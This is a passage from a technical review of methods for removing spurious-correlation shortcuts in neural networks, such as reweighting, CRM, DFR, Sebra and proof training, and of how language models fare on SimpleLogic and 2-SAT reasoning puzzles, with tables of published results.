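Builders who can't create new examples can still reweight the ones they have. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give an example with label y and feature value v the weight

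P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v).

This weight is how often the combination would occur if the label and the feature were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur. Statisticians call such ratios importance weights. In the set of 100 photographs, 55% show a cow and 50% show grass. A photograph of grass without a cow gets a weight of 0.45 × 0.50/0.05 = 4.5, and one of a cow on grass gets 0.55 × 0.50/0.45 ≈ 0.61. These weights leave the overall share of photographs with cows at 55%. Replacing P(y) with one half gives the weights used earlier, which make each cell half "cow" and half "no cow".

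Uneven weights make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of about the same precision. With the earlier weights, it is 46 for the 100 photographs. Dropping photographs while keeping grass at half leaves only 20, so reweighting makes better use of the data.

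The number of examples needed for each effective example is the average of 1/(4m(1 − m)) over the cells. When m is small, this is about half the number needed when each cell is filled separately, so it grows at the same rate. With d of the 70% features, it equals (1.76^d + 3)/4, which is 1.2 for one feature, 5.0 for five and 73 for ten. A dataset of 560,000 examples with ten such features would provide only about 7,700 effective examples.

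The most skewed cells cause a more serious problem. In that dataset, the one or two examples in which all ten features wrongly point to "true" would have to count as much as about 3,950 examples. There is also about a one in five chance that the dataset contains no such examples, in which case no weights can balance the cell. For this reason, Makar and colleagues assume overlap, meaning that every combination that would occur if the label and the feature were unrelated must also occur in the source. This is weaker than the strict overlap in D'Amour and colleagues' theorem because it sets no minimum share.

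Makar and colleagues also point out that reweighting alone removes the shortcut only when data are plentiful, and gives unstable results otherwise. They therefore add a penalty during training that rises as the network's internal representations of examples with the spurious feature become more different from those of examples without it.

The penalty works only with the weights. In the weighted data, cows are equally common with and without grass, so a network that ignores grass should represent both sets of photographs in the same way. In the original data, photographs with grass contain more cows, so the penalty would penalise the network for recognising cows. With the weights, the penalty narrows the range of possible models without excluding the best one, so less data is needed to choose among them.

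### Balancing fewer features

Some features that correlate with the label can't become shortcuts, because they don't affect the input except through the label. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, show that builders can leave these features unbalanced. Their running example is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Camera quality and the patient's sex both affect how the photograph looks. A high-sugar diet makes the disease more likely but probably doesn't otherwise change the retina, so a model can't detect the diet except through the disease.

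It is provably enough to make the label independent of the features that directly affect the input. The best predictor then uses only the part of the photograph that reflects the disease, and it performs equally well however the correlations change later. Overlap is also needed only for the features that directly affect the input, so each two-valued feature that the builders can ignore halves the number of cells.

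Builders who don't know which features affect the input can use two tests on each feature:

1. If the feature is unrelated to the label once all the other features are known, they can ignore it.
2. If the feature is unrelated to the input once the label and all the other features are known, they can ignore it too.

The second test is unreliable on raw photographs because tests of independence lose power as the data become more complex. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict the features from the photograph, then run the test on its predictions for the other half. In theory, the network must be very accurate. For two-valued features, its error rate must be lower than the smallest group's share of the examples, so rare combinations make this step harder too.

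The procedure was tried on a version of Waterbirds with 12 two-valued features. Only the background and an artificial camera mark affected the pictures, and the other ten features affected only the label. The procedure picked out exactly those two in all ten simulations. With raw pictures in the second test, it picked out both in only one simulation and found just one of them in the other nine.

The background matched the label about 75% of the time, and the camera mark about 65%. If the two features are independent given the label and the labels are equally common, k for balancing both is only 3.3. When the researchers reversed both correlations at test time, the model that accounted for these two features did better than one that accounted for all 12.

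Zheng and Makar's results on real retinal photographs are weaker. They added a mark that matched the label 90% of the time, trained on these photographs, and reversed the correlation for the test. Their method scored an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for reweighting alone. The standard error of their score was 0.026, so chance could explain most of the improvement, which they describe as vast. The experiment also used only one feature, so it didn't test whether they could choose the right ones.

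The result doesn't make the logic puzzles any easier to balance, because it assumes that the label and the features shape the input, as a disease changes how a retina looks. In SimpleLogic, the facts and rules determine the label, and all three of Zhang and colleagues' features are properties of the puzzle that a model can compute from the text.

### Learning without the missing combinations

If many features affect the input, overlap may still fail. Zheng and Makar note that no learning method can then generalise to the missing combinations without strong assumptions or additional data. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, propose one such assumption. They treat the label and the spurious features alike, as attributes of the input, and assume that each attribute affects the input separately:

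log P(input | attributes) = sum of one score for each attribute + a constant.

Each score depends on the input and the value of one attribute. The constant depends on the combination of values but not on the input, and it is the only term specific to a combination.

A model can therefore work out what a missing combination looks like from the others. Suppose the training data contain no photographs of grass without a cow. The scores for that combination are

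(grass, cow) − (no grass, cow) + (no grass, no cow).

The first two terms isolate the effect of grass, and the third supplies a scene without a cow. The same arithmetic works for more attributes. With a label and ten two-valued spurious features, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough to derive all 2,048. For attributes with many possible values, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen combinations needed grows almost in proportion to the number of attributes. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can derive combinations that this arithmetic doesn't cover.

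Their method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label and all the spurious features together. It adds up one score per attribute and corrects for how common each combination is in the training data.
2. Use the training data to estimate the constants for all combinations, including the missing ones.
3. At test time, treat all combinations as equally likely, and add up the probabilities of those with the same label.

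To test CRM, the researchers removed one group at a time from the training and validation data but kept it in the test data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of missing group. Logit correction is another method that adjusts a classifier's scores for how common each group is. The last row gives results for a version of CelebA with glasses, hats and earrings as spurious features alongside gender.

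| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| CelebA, four spurious features | 0.9 | 11.2 | 34.3 | 63.2 | 73.7 |

CRM had the highest score on every dataset, and its lead was largest with four spurious features. Without the estimated constants (step 2), CRM's score on ordinary CelebA fell from 81.8% to 58.9%. With no group missing, CRM offered no advantage on Waterbirds or ordinary CelebA, where GroupDRO scored 87.3% and 91.0%.

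These experiments removed only one group at a time, even when there were 32, so they don't show that a few combinations are enough for training. Better evidence comes from a simulation with seven to nine two-valued attributes, where training on about a tenth of the combinations kept accuracy within 10 percentage points of training on all of them. However, Mahajan and colleagues generated these data to fit their assumption exactly.

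The assumption fails when attributes change one another's effects. Suppose the attributes are the sentiment of a film review and whether it contains "not". Positive reviews without "not" often contain "good", while those with it may contain "not bad". Separate scores for the two attributes can't represent this, because the effect of sentiment on the wording depends on whether "not" is present. This may be why CRM lost 16 points on MultiNLI when a group was missing, but only about 7 on Waterbirds and ordinary CelebA.

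CRM also needs labels for every spurious feature in the training data. It has no separate score for features the builders haven't identified, so it doesn't protect against them.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns the features computed by earlier layers into a decision. If the earlier layers already represent both the cow and the grass, a model may only need to learn how much weight to give each. DFR, one of the methods that had uneven results on UrbanCars, relies on this. It trains the whole network on the unbalanced data, then retrains the last layer on a balanced set, which can therefore be small. *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025) notes that the aim is to need fewer labels for the spurious feature.

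The smaller set doesn't change k, however. For UrbanCars, where k is 181 with coverage preserved, a balanced set of 500 pictures requires sampling about 90,000, compared with 1.4 million for a set of 8,000. With four features of the same strength, the 500 pictures require sampling about 33 million. Both totals are 16 times lower than for a set of 8,000, but adding features multiplies them by the same factor. Ten two-valued features produce 2,048 groups, so 500 pictures can't cover them all.

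DFR does well with a single spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.1%, slightly above GroupDRO's 91.4%, according to results collected in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026).

Retraining only the last layer (DFR) has been less reliable with two spurious features. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the drops in accuracy on UrbanCars when the background, the object or both were unusual. The average drop was 20.9 points for DFR, 31.9 for ordinary training and 10.3 for GroupDRO. Retraining the last layer can't help much if the earlier layers have learned the spurious features well and the genuine one badly.

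### Balancing without labels for the features

Several recent methods are designed to find the exceptions without a list of the spurious features. They rely on networks' tendency to learn simple spurious features before more complicated genuine ones.

Zhao and colleagues first train a network on part of the data, often half or less, because they found that this makes its internal representation reflect the spurious features more strongly. Next, they weight the examples so that, within each label, the average and covariances of the representations match those of the whole dataset (covariances measure how pairs of values vary together). Finally, they train a new classifier with these weights.

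This is closer to balancing single features and pairs than to balancing all the features jointly, so it doesn't require examples in every cell. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for GroupDRO. On CivilComments, it was 75.0%, slightly above GroupDRO's 73.7%. The researchers didn't use feature labels, even to choose the model.

However, they tested only datasets with one known spurious feature each, and they limited the weights so that the largest within a label was at most 20 or 55 times the smallest, depending on the dataset. UrbanCars pictures in which both spurious features are unusual would need 361 times the weight of typical ones, which is more than either limit allows.

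Kappiyath and colleagues' method, Sebra, handles several spurious features by removing examples as the network learns them. Suppose cows usually appear on grass in daylight, and camels in the desert at night. The network first learns to use the background. Once it is confident about the examples that fit this pattern, Sebra removes them from the training data, and the network starts using the lighting. It has to learn the animals themselves only after Sebra has removed the examples that fit the lighting pattern too.

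Sebra ranks examples by the order in which they leave the training set. It then trains another network to give similar representations to examples that have the same label but different ranks, since these are less likely to share spurious features.

The researchers tested Sebra on UrbanCars and on a CelebA task of predicting whether a person is smiling, with age and gender as spurious features. "Usual mix" is again the accuracy on pictures with the same correlations as the training data.

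| Method | UrbanCars, usual mix | UrbanCars, worst group | CelebA, usual mix | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 33.2 | 96.4 | 36.0 |
| JTT | 95.8 | 33.3 | 91.9 | 38.7 |
| Sebra | 92.5 | 73.8 | 88.6 | 65.3 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 75.7 | 90.1 | 37.9 |

On UrbanCars, Sebra came close to GroupDRO, which had labels for both features. Sebra's large lead over GroupDRO on CelebA may be misleading, because GroupDRO's low worst-group score is hard to reconcile with its average drop of only 5.8 points on unusual pictures, the smallest in the comparison. All the methods, including Sebra, used a small validation set with feature labels to choose their settings.

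Fazla and Hashemi keep only a tenth of the training data. They train one network to learn only the spurious features, by giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it, and a second network to learn what the first one misses. An example's average loss during the first run measures how difficult its spurious features are to learn, and its average loss during the second does the same for its genuine features. The researchers first choose examples whose spurious features are difficult, which are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. They fill the remaining places with typical examples whose genuine features cover the whole range of difficulty.

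Ordinary training on the selected tenth of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the full dataset and 92.7% for a tenth balanced with group labels. On a version of UrbanCars, the corresponding figures were 84.3%, 66.0% and 84.0%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Keeping a tenth of the pictures happens to suit Waterbirds well. Its 4,795 training pictures include 240 exceptions, so a selection of about 480 that contains all of them is half exceptions. Balancing the background with known labels would also keep about a tenth of the pictures if coverage is allowed to change. The method therefore saves the work of labelling the backgrounds, but the builders still need to collect just as many pictures.

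Weak spurious features may escape all these methods. In Fazla and Hashemi's simplified model of training, a spurious feature dominates at first only if

(strength of the spurious feature) × (2α − 1) > strength of the genuine feature,

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the genuine one, but at α = 0.7 it has to be 2.5 times as strong. Ten features of the second kind would be very expensive to balance jointly, yet a network might not learn any of them early enough to reveal the exceptions.

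Relying on a single network can also leave some spurious features undetected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore combine several kinds of internal representation in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, because a feature hidden in one may be clearer in another.

A network would probably learn logic puzzles with long proofs late whether or not they break a pattern, so someone ranking examples by difficulty could mistake these puzzles for exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi designed their two scores to separate examples that break a pattern from those that are difficult for other reasons, but tested the scores only on pictures.

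## Later models on the same kind of puzzle

Large language models can now solve SimpleLogic puzzles without balanced training data, as long as they work through the steps before answering. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got only four of 3,600 puzzles wrong, although some required 11 steps. Unlike BERT in the 2022 experiment, it didn't have to learn the task from labeled puzzles. Its training on a very broad range of text lets it follow written instructions, and it reasons at length before answering.

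### Longer proofs and random strings

The GPT-5 result comes from *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, which tested models on two new sets of SimpleLogic puzzles with depths from 0 to 11. One set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random strings such as "a#d}" so that familiar associations between words could not help the models.

The researchers gave the large commercial models only brief instructions and the puzzle. They fine-tuned four smaller models on 40,000 puzzles with ordinary adjectives, 5,000 for each depth from 0 to 7. The examples included the proof as well as the label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all depths.

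| Model | Fine-tuned on puzzles | Ordinary adjectives | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 64 | 65 |
| Flan-T5-base | Yes | 76 | 54 |
| BART-base | Yes | 74 | 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 73 | 53 |
| BERT-base | Yes | 71 | 61 |

The researchers expected encoders such as BERT to do well because every position in an encoder can use information from the whole puzzle. Decoders, the design behind most chatbots, read from left to right, so they can't use later facts when processing a rule near the start. The results only partly support this explanation. BERT did best of the four fine-tuned models on random strings but worst on ordinary adjectives. The researchers attribute GPT-5's success to its size and built-in reasoning, but did not test the two separately.

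BERT's score here is also weak evidence about shortcuts, because BERT had not learned even its training task well. It averaged 78% at depths 0 to 7, which the training set covered, and 57% at depths 8 to 11. In the 2022 experiment, which used over ten times as many puzzles, it scored at least 95% on new puzzles generated by the same program.

Claude's low score on random strings probably has little to do with logic. At depth 0 the query is one of the listed facts, yet Claude got only 44.5% of these puzzles right. At depth 7 it got 44% of the provable puzzles right. Over all depths, it got 90% of the unprovable ones right. The researchers recorded a failed call to a model as 0, which is also the label for "false", so the scores would look much like this if about half of Claude's calls failed. Claude may instead have had trouble telling the strings apart.

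The researchers varied the depth and vocabulary of the test puzzles but did not balance the number of rules or facts. They took other precautions against shortcuts, such as making some puzzles unprovable by removing a condition that the proof needed and adding chains of rules that led away from the query. Accuracy alone does not show how much GPT-4.1 or BERT relied on statistical features.

GPT-5's score is more informative. The model saw no labeled examples from this generator, so it had little chance to learn how the number of rules correlated with the label in this data. It could still have used the general tendency for more rules to make a query provable, but that tendency is too rough to produce 99.9% accuracy.

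### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can do forward chaining one step at a time, because it reads each conclusion it has written before writing the next. The number of steps isn't limited by the number of layers, as it would be if the model had to answer immediately.

When GPT-4.1 had to answer immediately, its accuracy on ordinary adjectives fell from 94% at depth 1 to 74% at depth 2 and 51% at depth 4. At depth 4 it was right on 84% of the unprovable puzzles but only 23% of the provable ones, as if it answered "false" whenever there was no short proof. Broad training alone was evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

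GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of written steps. Vompa and Tammet tested the same open models, with about 30 billion parameters, with and without written steps. The puzzles came from both Rule-Priority and Label-Priority, with depths up to 6. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy on Label-Priority fell to about 50% from depth 2 onwards. Qwen 3 scored consistently above 90% on both sets when it wrote out its steps.

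This is better evidence against reliance on statistical features than a high score on one set would be, because some features predict the label in only one of the two sets. However, the prompt explained forward chaining and included an example step, so the experiment shows that Qwen 3 could carry out the procedure but doesn't show that it would have found the procedure from examples.

Newer models still benefit from written steps on tasks that require tracking several changes. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used logs of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. When the answer depended on at least two entries, Qwen3.8-27B was right 77% of the time if it answered immediately and 96% if it reasoned first.

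Training a model to reason did not help if it then had to answer without writing anything. Yang and colleagues built fast decision models from two versions of the same network, one of which had learned to reason before answering. On a set of real decisions, the smaller pair scored 87.2% and 87.4%. On the project logs, the version that had learned to reason scored 50%, compared with 70% for the other version.

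### Changing the surface but not the answer

A direct test for shortcuts would change a puzzle's superficial features while keeping its logic the same. Yang and colleagues did something similar with the project logs. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options without writing anything, on logs with 16 entries about the person in question. The table shows the results of changing the rest of the log while keeping the question and the correct answer the same.

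| Version of the log | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with other people's entries mixed in | 61% |
| Only the relevant person's entries | 100% |
| Relevant entries together at the end, others kept | 64% |
| Relevant entries together at the end, others replaced by essay text | 99% |

Jev had trouble keeping one person's entries separate from similar entries about other people. Length was not the problem, since essay text of the same length did almost no harm. Irrelevant rules in a logic puzzle could be similarly hard to separate from the relevant ones, because they look just like them.

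Models that write out their steps can be sensitive to irrelevant changes too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2-SAT, a different type of puzzle. Each line is a claim that at least one of two statements is true, such as "room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark", and the model has to decide whether all the lines can be true together. As in SimpleLogic, this involves following chains of implications. For example, if room 1 is not lit, room 2 must be dark, which may in turn determine whether room 3 is lit.

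The hardest puzzles were contradictory ones, where such chains lead from a statement to its opposite and back. The two strongest models, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B, recognised 98% and 95% of the contradictions in puzzles with 10 lines, but 77% and 40% in puzzles with 100 lines. GPT-OSS never ran out of space for its reasoning, so a length limit didn't cause its errors.

A correct yes-or-no answer did not always mean that the model had solved the puzzle. For one type of solvable puzzle with 50 lines, GPT-OSS always answered that a solution existed, but only 8% of the solutions it gave were valid. It may have guessed, or made a small mistake in a mostly correct solution. Llama-3.3-70B was more clearly biased towards "yes", answering it for 88% of the contradictory puzzles.

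Es-sebbani and colleagues then made changes that left the correct answer the same:

- Shuffling the lines significantly changed accuracy on every type of puzzle, and improved it on one.
- Adding irrelevant lines about new rooms or people reduced accuracy on the three types of solvable puzzle. It made no significant difference for the contradictory ones.
- Switching between six fixed sentence patterns had little effect, but having a language model rewrite the lines as a story lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

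These results show that the models don't follow a fully reliable procedure, but they don't show that the models guess from summary statistics. A model that occasionally makes a mistake in a long chain of reasoning would also do worse on puzzles with added irrelevant lines. The direction of the errors would help distinguish these explanations. In SimpleLogic, one could add rules whose conditions can never be proved, which leaves the label unchanged. A model that relies on the number of rules should then answer "true" more often, while one that makes occasional reasoning mistakes should wrongly answer both "true" and "false" more often.

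Neither Es-sebbani and colleagues nor *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* reports this comparison. It would be easy to run, because comparing each puzzle with an edited copy of itself doesn't require a jointly balanced dataset.

### Learning from labels alone

Large pretrained models are a poor test of whether a network can learn to reason from labeled puzzles, because they have also learned from much other data. Vompa and Tammet tested this more directly by training small eight-layer transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles. The networks either answered directly or wrote out a proof first.

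To weaken the shortcuts, the researchers gave each training puzzle a close match with the opposite label where they could. They made unprovable puzzles provable by adding a rule that completed a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. They made provable puzzles unprovable by removing rules or facts, and usually added similar ones that did not restore the proof. This reduced the label's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.49 to 0.13.

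This needs much less data than joint balancing, since the dataset only doubled in size, but the pairs don't balance every combination of features. Edited puzzles with more rules are more likely to be labeled "false", the reverse of the pattern in the originals. A network that could tell edited puzzles from originals could therefore still use the number of rules to predict the label.

Two further experiments changed the training method. In the first, joint training, the network learned both to answer directly and to write out proofs, but could not look at the proof when answering directly. The second let every part of the puzzle use information from every other part, as in BERT. The table gives accuracy at depths up to 6, mostly from single training runs.

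| Training method | Direct, Rule-Priority | Direct, Label-Priority | With steps, Rule-Priority | With steps, Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87.9 | 56.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Basic, with pairs | 55.7 | 58.2 | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| Both changes | 98.4 | 81.0 | 99.7 | 94.2 |
| Both changes, with pairs | 98.4 | 85.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 |

With basic training, a network that answered directly did little better than chance on puzzles from the other program. Weakening the shortcuts almost stopped it from learning, rather than making it learn the right procedure, and its accuracy on Rule-Priority fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that removing the shortcuts left the network with little to learn from, as in the parity experiments.

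Learning to write proofs provided that guidance, even for direct answers. Across all the combinations tested, joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers on Label-Priority by an average of 19 points. Once the network had this help, the pairs became useful too. In three repeated runs, adding the pairs to joint training raised direct accuracy from 76.9% to 85.2%, and accuracy with written steps from 91.4% to 96.4%. The gain for direct answers was about as large when the researchers kept the total number of training puzzles the same.

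At the proof depths used in training, much deeper networks, with 128 layers, were about as accurate when they answered directly as when they wrote out a proof, although they had also learned from proofs. Problems that needed longer proofs remained difficult to answer directly. On Label-Priority at proof depths 7 to 12, the eight-layer network with both changes and the pairs was 63% accurate when it answered directly, compared with 87% when it wrote out the steps.

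Zhang and colleagues' wider claim, that learning to reason from data is difficult, therefore still holds for small networks that see only puzzles and labels and have to answer immediately. The claim is much weaker for networks that also learn from worked proofs, because these generalised well without joint balancing. SimpleLogic puzzles of this size are no longer a serious challenge for the strongest pretrained models. GPT-5 solved almost all of them more than a year ago, but it needed far more computation than BERT. Its test runs took about 91 hours on average, while BERT's took about ten minutes.
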